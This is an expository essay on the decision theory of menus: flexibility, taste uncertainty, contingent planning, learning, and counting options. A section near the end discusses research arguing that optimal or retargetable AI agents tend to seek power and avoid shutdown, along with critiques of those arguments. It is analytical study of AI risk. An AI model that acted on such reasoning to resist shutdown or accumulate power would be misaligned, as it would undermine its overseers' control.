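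The uniqueness result also assumes that each taste follows expected utility theory. Suppose a diner with one settled taste faces a coin toss between steak and fish, and must choose red or white wine before the coin lands. She values the toss by its expected utility with the better wine for that toss. If we can't see the wine, her ranking looks like that of someone with two tastes, one for each wine. Dekel and colleagues note that a single taste outside expected utility theory can require several tastes within it. This diner violates independence, but she satisfies the weaker condition they need for uniqueness, that adding coin tosses between options already on a menu makes no difference.

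To recover probabilities, they suggest adding something whose value doesn't depend on the diner's mood, such as money. Suppose small sums are worth the same to her in any mood, and a dollar off the chicken would never change what she orders. The discount is worth a dollar on evenings she wants chicken and nothing otherwise. If she would pay 10 cents for it in advance, she thinks she will want chicken one evening in ten. Similar offers for the other dishes can refute these assumptions. If she is certain to order steak or chicken, what she would pay for the two discounts should add up to a dollar.

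### Aversion to planning for both outcomes

The second step in the defence of independence fails when it takes effort to work out what one wants. For the reluctant thinker, satisfying her craving was worth 3 and the effort of identifying it reduced that value by 1.5, so the menu of steak, chicken and fish was worth 1.5. Suppose a soup is worth 1.4 in every mood, so she prefers the three-dish menu to the soup. Now suppose we mix each menu half and half with {soup}.

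- Mixing {soup} with itself leaves her with soup, worth 1.4.
- Mixing the three dishes with {soup} means that she must pick a dish before a coin toss decides whether she gets it. Thinking would cost 1.5 and raise the average by only ½ × 2 = 1, so she picks a dish without thinking. The menu is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.4 = 1.2.

Her preference reverses, which violates independence. If she could see the coin land first, she would think only when her choice mattered, and the average would be ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.4 = 1.45.

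Ergin and Sarver replace independence with a weaker condition, *aversion to contingent planning*: if A ≽ B, then A ≽ λA + (1 − λ)B. In their example, a coin toss decides between a seafood restaurant serving tuna and salmon and a steak restaurant serving filet mignon and ribeye. Someone who has to name a dish for each restaurant before the toss must think about two choices but will use only one. From this and other conditions, they derive a formula in which the agent picks the best way of thinking after subtracting its disutility. Here too, the weights are positive exactly when the ranking is monotonic.

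Someone who strictly prefers a mixture of two menus to either menu would refute their model, and Gorno and Natenzon's pessimist has this preference. The pessimist who valued only the full menu ranked plain menus the same way as the reluctant thinker. For the pessimist, {steak, chicken} and {fish} are each worth 0 in the worst case, because she may crave a missing dish. A half-and-half mixture of the two always gives her an even chance of the dish she craves, so its worst-case value is 1.5. For the reluctant thinker, the mixture and the two menus are each worth 1.

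### Menus that depend on public events

Another way to learn more from an agent's choices is to offer menus that depend on events everyone can observe, such as the weather. In Nehring's 1999 theory, the agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a menu to every such event. Nehring assumes that each future taste divides the options into just two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. The value of a menu is then the probability that it will contain something acceptable. Under this assumption, the agent's ranking of acts uniquely determines how likely each set of options is to be the acceptable one.

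Most people's tastes have more than two levels, but we can split such tastes into ones that have only two. The diner in the mood for steak got a utility of 1 from steak, 0.4 from fish and 0 from chicken. She would value every menu of dishes the same if she found only steak acceptable with probability 0.6, and both steak and fish acceptable with probability 0.4. Splitting her chicken mood in the same way turns her two moods into four, so we can't tell whether she has two moods with intermediate utilities or four without them. This illustrates Dekel and colleagues' remark that Nehring's set of tastes is typically larger than it needs to be.

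His theory makes predictions that go beyond the ranking of plain menus. Suppose a fair coin is unrelated to the diner's tastes, and compare two acts:

- {steak, fish} if heads and {chicken, fish} if tails;
- {steak, chicken, fish} if heads and {fish} if tails.

The first act is at least as good as the second. If fish is acceptable, both acts always offer her something acceptable. If only steak or only chicken is acceptable, each act gives her an even chance of getting it. If steak and chicken are acceptable but fish is not, the first act always offers her something acceptable, while the second does so only half the time.

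A diner who strictly prefers the second act refutes the theory. Suppose she ranks menus by the number of dishes, valuing one dish at 1, two at 4 and three at 9, so the third dish adds more than the second. Uncertainty about tastes can explain her ranking of plain menus, as it can any strictly monotonic ranking. But she values the first act at 4 and the second at 5. So choices between acts can rule out some explanations based on uncertain tastes that no choice between plain menus could.

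*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) combines public events with menus of lotteries. In its example, a retailer signs a contract that lets her choose her order tomorrow, when she will privately know whether demand is high or low. The contract can't depend on demand, but it can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. She expects high demand to be more likely when confidence is high.

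Suppose the index is equally likely to be high or low. To recover her beliefs, we improve an option that she would use only when demand is high, for example by raising the chance that a large order is filled. If she is indifferent between a one-point increase when confidence is high and a two-point increase when it is low, then she must think high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high. Suppose a similar comparison shows that she thinks low demand is only a third as likely when confidence is high. Let x be the probability of high demand when confidence is low. Since the two probabilities when confidence is high must add up to one,

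2x + (1 − x)/3 = 1,

so x = 0.4. She expects high demand with probability 0.4 when confidence is low and 0.8 when it is high.

If she learned nothing about demand from the index, both ratios would be one and the equation would hold for any x. Sadowski's general condition, *relevant objective states*, rules this out. It says that if adding menu A to menu B makes B better given some public event, then she must prefer one of the two menus to the other given at least one public event, though not necessarily the same one. When his formula fits her choices and we know the probabilities of the events, the condition holds exactly when only one set of beliefs about her tastes is consistent with those choices. It can hold only if there are at least as many public events as tastes.

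We would refute the condition by finding two menus that the retailer ranks equally at every value of the index, but whose union she prefers to either menu at some values. His wider model fails if she would pay to remove an option at some value of the index, or if her choices violate independence.

But Sadowski assumes that the index changes only how likely each taste is, not how strongly the retailer cares about satisfying it. He proves that this assumption doesn't restrict her choices between contracts, so those choices can't refute it. If a sale in high demand matters more to her when confidence is high, the 0.8 partly measures how much she cares. Sadowski says that using the recovered beliefs to forecast her orders is a further assumption. Her actual orders could refute it, for example if demand turned out high on only half of the days with high confidence.

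### Matching menus with later choices

Ahn and Sarver use later choices directly. They observe how an agent ranks menus of lotteries and how often she picks each lottery from a menu, and ask whether one set of tastes can explain both. Two conditions link the two kinds of data:

1. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better, she sometimes chooses that option from the larger menu.
2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not just to break a tie, then adding it makes the menu strictly better.

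The requirement that she would still sometimes choose the option after any sufficiently small change to it and the rest of the menu rules out ties. If each kind of data fits its own standard model with finitely many tastes, one set of tastes with the same probabilities and utilities can explain both kinds if and only if the two conditions hold.

A diner who pays to have chicken on the menu but never orders it violates the first condition. Ahn and Sarver suggest that such behaviour may show a pure preference for freedom of choice. A diner who sometimes orders chicken for its own sake, but wouldn't have paid anything to have it on the menu, violates the second. If she violates only the second condition, we can describe her as having overlooked some of her future tastes while correctly judging the relative probabilities of the rest.

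The combined data determine the probabilities and make differences in utility comparable across states. The probabilities come entirely from how often she chooses each option, so the method can't identify a diner who foresees all her tastes but misjudges how likely they are. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to want steak or chicken, gets a utility of 1 from whichever she wants, and ends up wanting chicken one evening in ten. Ahn and Sarver's method sets the probability of wanting chicken at 0.1. To fit her ranking of menus, it sets the utility of getting chicken when she wants it at 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the utility of getting steak when she wants it at 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. This represents her as making no mistake and caring nine times as much about getting chicken when she wants it as about getting steak when she wants that. The discount on chicken could reveal the mistake, since she would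 pay 50 cents in advance for a dollar off a dish that she orders one evening in ten.

It is also hard in practice to observe how often she chooses each dish, because this takes many evenings, and by the end she may have learned about tastes she didn't know she had.

### Known aims and unknown facts

We can separate beliefs from utilities more easily if the agent's aims are settled and only the facts are uncertain. *Preferences with Multiple Forecasts* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are looking for work and agree on how likely each skill is to be in demand. Alice expects to learn a lot about demand before she picks a job, while Bob expects to learn little.

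For example, suppose one of two skills will be in demand, with equal probability. Each skill has a specialised job, worth 1 if the skill is in demand and 0 if not. Alice expects a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, so a menu of the two specialised jobs is worth 0.9 to her. Bob's forecast will be right 60 per cent of the time, so the same menu is worth 0.6 to him. If the alternative is a stable job worth 0.7 whatever happens, Alice prefers the menu and Bob prefers the stable job.

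Alice's information is better than Bob's in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, because she could reproduce his forecast by reversing her own at random 37.5 per cent of the time. In the theory of subjective learning that Dillenberger, Sadowski and colleagues published in 2014, an agent values a menu by the utility she expects from choosing the best act in it after learning privately about the facts. They show that, when two agents have the same utilities and prior beliefs, one has a stronger preference for flexibility exactly when her information is better in Blackwell's sense. A stronger preference here means that she prefers a menu to a single act whenever the other agent does.

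Two kinds of preference would refute this theory. Private information alone can't explain a strict preference for a smaller menu. And the menu of two specialised jobs is worth at most 1 under any forecast, so someone who prefers it to a stable job worth more than 1 must value it for some other reason.

Nakamura and Yanagita ask how a government should rank menus of jobs when the people choosing from them disagree about what they will learn. They study two simple rules:

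- Under the *unanimity rule*, menu A is at least as good as menu B if it is at least as good according to everyone's forecast.
- Under the *veto rule*, A is at least as good as B if it is at least as good according to at least one person's forecast.

The unanimity rule can't rank the two specialised jobs against the stable one, because Alice and Bob disagree. The veto rule ranks the stable job equally with the two specialised ones, and would still do so if the stable job were worth 0.8. But everyone agrees that a stable job worth 0.8 is better than one worth 0.7, so the veto rule isn't transitive. The paper also covers a hierarchical rule, under which A is at least as good as B if everyone in at least one of several designated groups thinks so.

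All three rules are monotonic, because nobody in the model is ever worse off with more jobs to choose from. Monotonicity can therefore hold even when completeness or transitivity fails. Finding two menus that the government couldn't rank would refute the veto rule, and finding a cycle in its rankings would refute the unanimity rule. A strict preference for removing a job would refute all three.

Private information can also make a larger menu worse, if someone later judges the choice with the benefit of hindsight. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, a paper from August 2026, study an agent who expects this kind of scrutiny. Let I(A) be the expected utility she gets by choosing from menu A with her private information, and let H(A) be what she would get if she knew all the facts before choosing. The value of the menu is

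V(A) = I(A) − K · (H(A) − I(A)),

where K measures how heavily hindsight criticism weighs on her. Their example is a physician whose patients are equally likely to be of two types. An established treatment is worth 10 for the first type and 1 for the second, and a standard treatment is worth 5 and 6. A test gives either type a probability of 0.6. She picks the established treatment when the first type is more likely and the standard one otherwise, which gives her 6 on average. With hindsight she would get 8, so the menu is worth 6 − 2K.

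An experimental treatment worth 14 for the first type and −2.5 for the second would raise her average to 6.5. But it would also raise the hindsight standard to 10, so the larger menu is worth 6.5 − 3.5K. If K is above one third, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment available, even though she would use it half the time.

Monotonicity fails here, but a weaker condition that Cheung and Wang call *conservatism* still holds. Under conservatism, adding an option never makes a menu worse if, in each possible state, something already on the menu would do at least as well. Such an option can't raise the hindsight standard. Suppose a treatment is worth 5.8 for either type. It is a good compromise when the test is uninformative, and nobody could later criticise the physician for passing it over. If she still prefers the menu without it, scrutiny of this kind can't be the reason.

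A strict preference for a smaller menu shows, within this model, that K is positive. But we can't infer from a monotonic ranking that K is zero. Suppose the physician's test reveals the patient's type three times in four and is otherwise useless, and that K = 1. Let N(A) be the value of choosing from A without any information. Then I(A) = 0.75H(A) + 0.25N(A), and

V(A) = 2I(A) − H(A) = 0.5H(A) + 0.5N(A).

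A physician who faces no scrutiny and learns the patient's type half the time gives every menu exactly the same value as the physician who worries about criticism. Both have monotonic rankings.

Cheung and Wang show that the physician's ranking of menus determines only the smallest K and the least information that fit it. This K is zero exactly when the ranking is monotonic. To find the actual K, we also need to see which treatments she goes on to choose. Scrutiny does not affect that choice, because the hindsight standard is the same whichever treatment she picks. We can therefore infer from her choices how good her information is, and combine this with her ranking to find K.

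## Comparing non-nested menus when tastes are equally likely

With ten options, monotonicity leaves nearly nine in ten pairs of menus unranked. Evidence about an agent's tastes can settle many of these pairs, but sometimes nobody has such evidence. A common response is to treat all the options alike, because we have no reason to expect the agent to want one more than another. We can then rank any two menus by size, even if neither contains the other.

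### The best of n options

Suppose a diner knows nothing about the dishes at a new restaurant but will find out how much she wants each one before she orders. If the dishes' utilities are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a menu of n dishes is worth n/(n + 1) to her on average. This is the same as for the diner who had to think about each dish, before subtracting the effort.

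To see why, imagine an extra dish that is not on the menu. Each of the n + 1 dishes is equally likely to be the best, so the extra dish is better than everything on the menu with probability 1/(n + 1). If the best dish on the menu is worth b, the extra dish is better than it with probability 1 − b. So 1 − b averages 1/(n + 1), and b averages n/(n + 1).

| Dishes on the menu | Average utility of the best dish | Gain from the last dish added |
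|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.002 |

This gives the cardinality ranking, which Pattanaik and Xu derived from axioms about freedom. Here the number of dishes matters only because a longer menu is more likely to include something she will love. If the best possible dish is worth $30 more to her than the worst, she would pay $5 to add a second dish to the menu, $2.50 to add a third and 27 cents to add a tenth.

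The ranking holds under weaker assumptions. If swapping the utilities of any two dishes leaves the probabilities unchanged, menus of the same size tie and a larger menu is at least as good as a smaller one. The larger menu may be no better. For example, if exactly one of three dishes will upset her stomach and she likes the other two equally, a menu of any two is as good as a menu of all three.

The size of the gains depends on the distribution. Suppose each dish is worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A menu of ten dishes is then worth 0.096 and a menu of twenty is worth 0.182, so doubling the menu nearly doubles its value. In the table, going from ten dishes to twenty adds less than 5 per cent.

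Knowing the value of even one dish changes the ranking. If she knows that steak is worth 0.8 to her, she prefers a menu of unfamiliar dishes to steak alone only if it has at least five dishes.

### Which menu has the best option

Suppose one menu has m options, another has k options, and they have none in common. If all orderings of the m + k options are equally likely, without ties, each option has the same chance of being the best. The menu of m options therefore contains the best option overall with probability m/(m + k).

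The menus {chicken, fish} and {steak} contain three dishes, which can be ranked in six ways. Steak comes first in two of these rankings and chicken or fish in the other four, so the larger menu contains the top-ranked dish with probability 2/3. If we add soup to the larger menu, there are 24 rankings. Steak comes first in six of them, so the probability rises to 3/4.

If the menus overlap, let a be the number of options only in A, b the number only in B, and c the number in both. A is strictly better with probability a/(a + b + c), and B is strictly better with probability b/(a + b + c). Otherwise they tie. When A contains B, b is zero, so A is never worse, as monotonicity requires.

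These probabilities don't measure how much better the larger menu is on average. A menu of 100 dishes beats a separate menu of 50 with probability 2/3, the same as for two dishes against one. But if utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, the larger menu is worth only 0.01 more on average in the first case, compared with 0.17 in the second.

### The agent's uncertainty and the observer's

In the first calculation, the diner didn't yet know what she would want. The probability m/(m + k) can also describe an observer's guess about a diner who already knows what she wants.

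Imagine 600 diners choosing between {steak} and {chicken, fish}, with 100 diners for each of the six possible rankings of the three dishes. If they all know their tastes, 200 book {steak} and 400 book {chicken, fish}. If none of them knows her tastes yet and each thinks her utilities for the dishes are independent and uniform, all 600 book {chicken, fish}.

The 400 diners who know their tastes and book the larger menu don't value having two dishes. Each wants one of them and would give up the other for a penny. A diner who is still unsure wouldn't give up either dish for a penny, because it may turn out to be the one she wants. So correctly predicting that most agents will choose the larger menu doesn't show that any of them prefers having more options.

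### Counting reward functions

AI safety researchers have used the observer's version of the argument to ask whether artificial agents will tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied agents in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *reward function* assigns a reward to every state and represents the agent's goal. The agent follows the best plan for its reward function, but an observer may not know which reward function it has.

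Suppose going left leads to one state the agent can never leave, going right leads to a choice of two such states, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the left state's reward with that of either state on the right makes right strictly better. So each reward function that favours left has two rearranged versions that favour right.

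Their general condition is that one set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of the other, meaning we can swap the names of states in pairs so that everything the agent could do after going left becomes something it could do after going right. Having more options isn't always enough. For example, a menu of two coin tosses between dishes doesn't contain a relabelled copy of {steak}, because no renaming of dishes turns a coin toss into a certainty.

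If the agent cares about rewards along the way, the copy must also match in timing. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, we need to compare only the states, or cycles of states, where it could stay for good. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions then favour avoiding shutdown, provided the agent could settle in at least two other states.

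Rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a list of versions of that function. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions, in the sense used here, if on every such list the first action is strictly better in at least as many versions as the second is. An action can therefore count as better for "most" reward functions when it is strictly better in exactly half of the versions.

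The definition also counts every version equally, and Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice. A diner who wants only steak has two rearranged versions, one who wants only chicken and one who wants only fish. Two of these three diners favour {chicken, fish}, but if nine in ten actual diners want only steak, those nine will still book {steak}.

The agent's uncertainty and the observer's can even favour different choices. Suppose a diner can start at a steakhouse and then walk on to a restaurant that serves chicken and fish if she likes. She can also go straight to the second restaurant, but then she can't come back for steak. Her utilities are uniform, and the extra walk is a slight nuisance. If she will find out what she wants only after she sets out, she should start at the steakhouse, because the best of three dishes has an expected utility of 3/4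 and the best of two has 2/3. If she already knows, she starts there only if she wants steak, to which an observer who doesn't know her tastes gives a probability of 1/3. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to show that the action with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. The result only requires that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n rearranged versions that lead to the larger set, with no version counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player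 has five possible opening moves, one of which is climbing down. If the agent takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to one of the other four moves as to climbing down.

One of their examples is an agent that ignores its goal and picks an outcome at random. Suppose that in Pac-Man it can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. It survives two times in three, although it has no preferences. An agent can therefore tend to end up with more options without wanting anything.

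Turner has since doubted how much the work on optimal agents matters in practice. In May 2023, he added a note to his post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, calling its argument correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He argued that real systems don't follow optimal plans and that reward functions are not goals. Rewards mostly adjust the system during training, and it may end up pursuing something other than reward.

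### When the count gives no answer

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how far we can predict an agent's choices without knowing its goals. His agents are certain that their utilities won't change, and they choose between positions that each offer a menu of lotteries over outcomes. He assumes that an agent's utility function comes from a distribution that doesn't favour any outcome over another, doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. He doesn't assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed.

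If one menu contains every lottery in another and at least one more, an agent of this kind is more likely to choose the larger menu. Between {steak, chicken} and {steak}, for example, half the diners prefer the larger menu because they like chicken better. The other half are indifferent, and if they toss a coin, three quarters of all diners choose the larger menu.

With some idealisation, the choice between survival and death is a choice between nested menus. A dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can also do, so the single lottery available after death is also on the living agent's menu. But Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely if ever face nested menus, since nearly every choice closes off an option that another would leave open.

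A relabelled copy gives a weaker result. If one menu contains a relabelled copy of another, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but extra lotteries may not make it any more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, restated with dishes, the first menu has a single lottery, which gives steak with probability 1/2, chicken with probability 1/3 and fish with probability 1/6. The second menu has two lotteries:

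- steak with probability 1/3, chicken with probability 1/2 and fish with probability 1/6;
- steak with probability 1/6, chicken with probability 2/3 and fish with probability 1/6.

Swapping the names of steak and chicken turns the lottery on the first menu into the first lottery on the second. The second menu also has an extra lottery, but it appeals only to agents who would choose that menu anyway. Agents who prefer steak to chicken choose the first menu and those who prefer chicken choose the second, so each menu attracts half of them.

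Some menus can't be ranked this way. Suppose one restaurant lets the diner veto one of three dishes and then tosses a coin to choose between the other two. Another asks her to name a favourite, then serves it with probability 3/5 and each of the other two dishes with probability 1/5.

| Diner | Utilities of the three dishes | Value of the veto | Value of naming a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
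| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Someone who is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad dish, while someone who is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good dish. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions can always match what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

If the best dish has utility 1, the worst 0 and the middle one u, the veto is worth 1/2 + u/2 and naming a favourite is worth 3/5 + u/5, so the veto is better when u is above 1/3. If utilities are independent and uniform, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and two thirds of diners prefer the veto. If the middle dish is usually almost as bad as the worst, most prefer to name a favourite. Neither assumption favours one dish over another, so symmetry between the dishes doesn't determine which restaurant most diners will choose. When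 menus offer guaranteed outcomes, symmetry is enough to rank every pair by size. The problem arises when the agent controls only the probabilities, as in most real decisions.

Tarsney grants that it is easier to predict what an agent will do if it could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives the agent a menu that contains every other menu, so no agent that maximises expected utility prefers another menu to it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

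This doesn't mean that every agent will try to get it. If the agent's favourite outcome has a utility of 1 and a failed attempt has a utility of 0, the agent will try only if its chance of success is greater than the utility it could have without trying. An agent with a 10 per cent chance won't try if its alternative is worth more than 0.1. Tarsney makes a similar qualification, and adds that power will predict agents' choices less well in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking it is risky and may mean giving up other things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. He doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

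### Two near-identical cars

Even when each option's outcome is certain, the number of options on a menu depends on how we tell them apart. Suppose one dealer has a red car and a blue car of the same model, and another has a van. If we count the two colours separately, there are three options, and the first dealer has the buyer's favourite with probability 2/3. If the buyer doesn't care about colour, there are only two options, and the probability is 1/2. We could also list the van separately in white, grey and black, which would give the second dealer three options to the first dealer's two.

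A commenter on Turner's post raised this problem, pointing out that the ratio changes if we split one option into several and leave the others alone. Turner agreed that the argument assumes roughly the same level of detail throughout. Splitting every option into the same number of versions leaves the ratio unchanged, but we still have to decide which level of detail to start from.

Shutdown raises the same difficulty. It counts as one outcome if the agent doesn't care what happens afterwards, but if the agent does care, there may be as many outcomes with shutdown as without it.

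Treating the red car, the blue car and the van symmetrically assumes that the buyer's opinion of the red car is no better a guide to her opinion of the blue car than to her opinion of the van. Suppose instead that the two cars are worth exactly the same to her with probability q, and that her utilities are otherwise independent. The first dealer then has her favourite with probability q/2 + 2(1 − q)/3, or 2/3 − q/6. This depends on q, which is a fact about her tastes.

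### Similarity and weights

An obvious fix is to give similar options less credit. Barberà and colleagues note that several similar options may offer less freedom than the same number of distinct ones, and that formalising this requires a definition of diversity. They cite work by Klemisch-Ahlert and by Pattanaik and Xu.

The simplest method is to sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. The two cars then count as one option and the van as another. But similarity doesn't always sort options into separate groups. A hatchback may resemble an estate car, and the estate car may resemble a van, although the hatchback and the van have little in common. We could instead count the fewest groups needed to cover all the options when every pair within a group must be similar. These three vehicles need two groups. Adding an option never lowers this number, so the method is monotonic.

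To use it, we have to judge whether each pair of options is similar. To measure freedom, we might rely on public standards of similarity. To predict choices, we need the agent's own judgement, since a buyer who hates red will not treat the two cars as the same.

Leaving out options that nobody reasonable would choose doesn't solve this problem. Pattanaik and Xu also proposed counting only the options that are best on the menu under at least one reasonable preference, including ties. If everyone is indifferent about colour, anyone who wants a car will rank the red and blue cars as tied for best, so both still count.

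The rule also violates monotonicity. In Gustafsson's insurance example, the menu of buying and skipping scores two, but adding free insurance lowers the score to one. A second version of the rule excludes any option that is worse, by every reasonable preference, than something on the other menu. Buying and skipping then no longer count in the comparison, so the larger menu scores higher, by one to zero.

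Another repair is to give options unequal weights. Barberà and colleagues describe a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, who consider a society in which scarcity limits how many people can have each option. They assume that one complete and transitive ranking by freedom applies to everyone's menus, that adding options to a menu increases freedom, and that merely reallocating options can't make everyone freer. It follows that each option has a numerical weight and that menus are ranked by the total weight of their options.

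Suppose one person has {steak, fish} and another has {chicken, soup}, and they exchange fish for soup. If soup goes better with steak than fish does, and fish goes better with chicken than soup does, both might say they have gained. The assumption about reallocation rules this out. If options are given weights, the first person gains only if soup has a greater weight than fish, in which case the second does not gain.

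Weights can reflect differences in importance between options, but not similarity between them. If the red and blue cars are equally good on their own, they must have the same weight, so adding the blue car to the red one doubles the total. Giving the blue car a tiny weight would avoid this, but it would also put {blue car} far below {red car}. We would also still have to find a weight for every option, because the theorem proves only that such weights exist.

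The taste-uncertainty formula can allow for both importance and similarity, if we know how likely each combination of tastes is. Suppose the buyer wants the van with probability 0.5, would be equally happy with either car with probability 0.4, wants only the red car with probability 0.05 and wants only the blue car with probability 0.05. She gets a utility of 1 from a vehicle she wants and 0 from any other. Each car alone is worth 0.45 to her, and the two cars together are worth 0.5, the same as the van. Adding the second car to the first raises her expected utility by 0.05, while adding the van raises it by 0.5.
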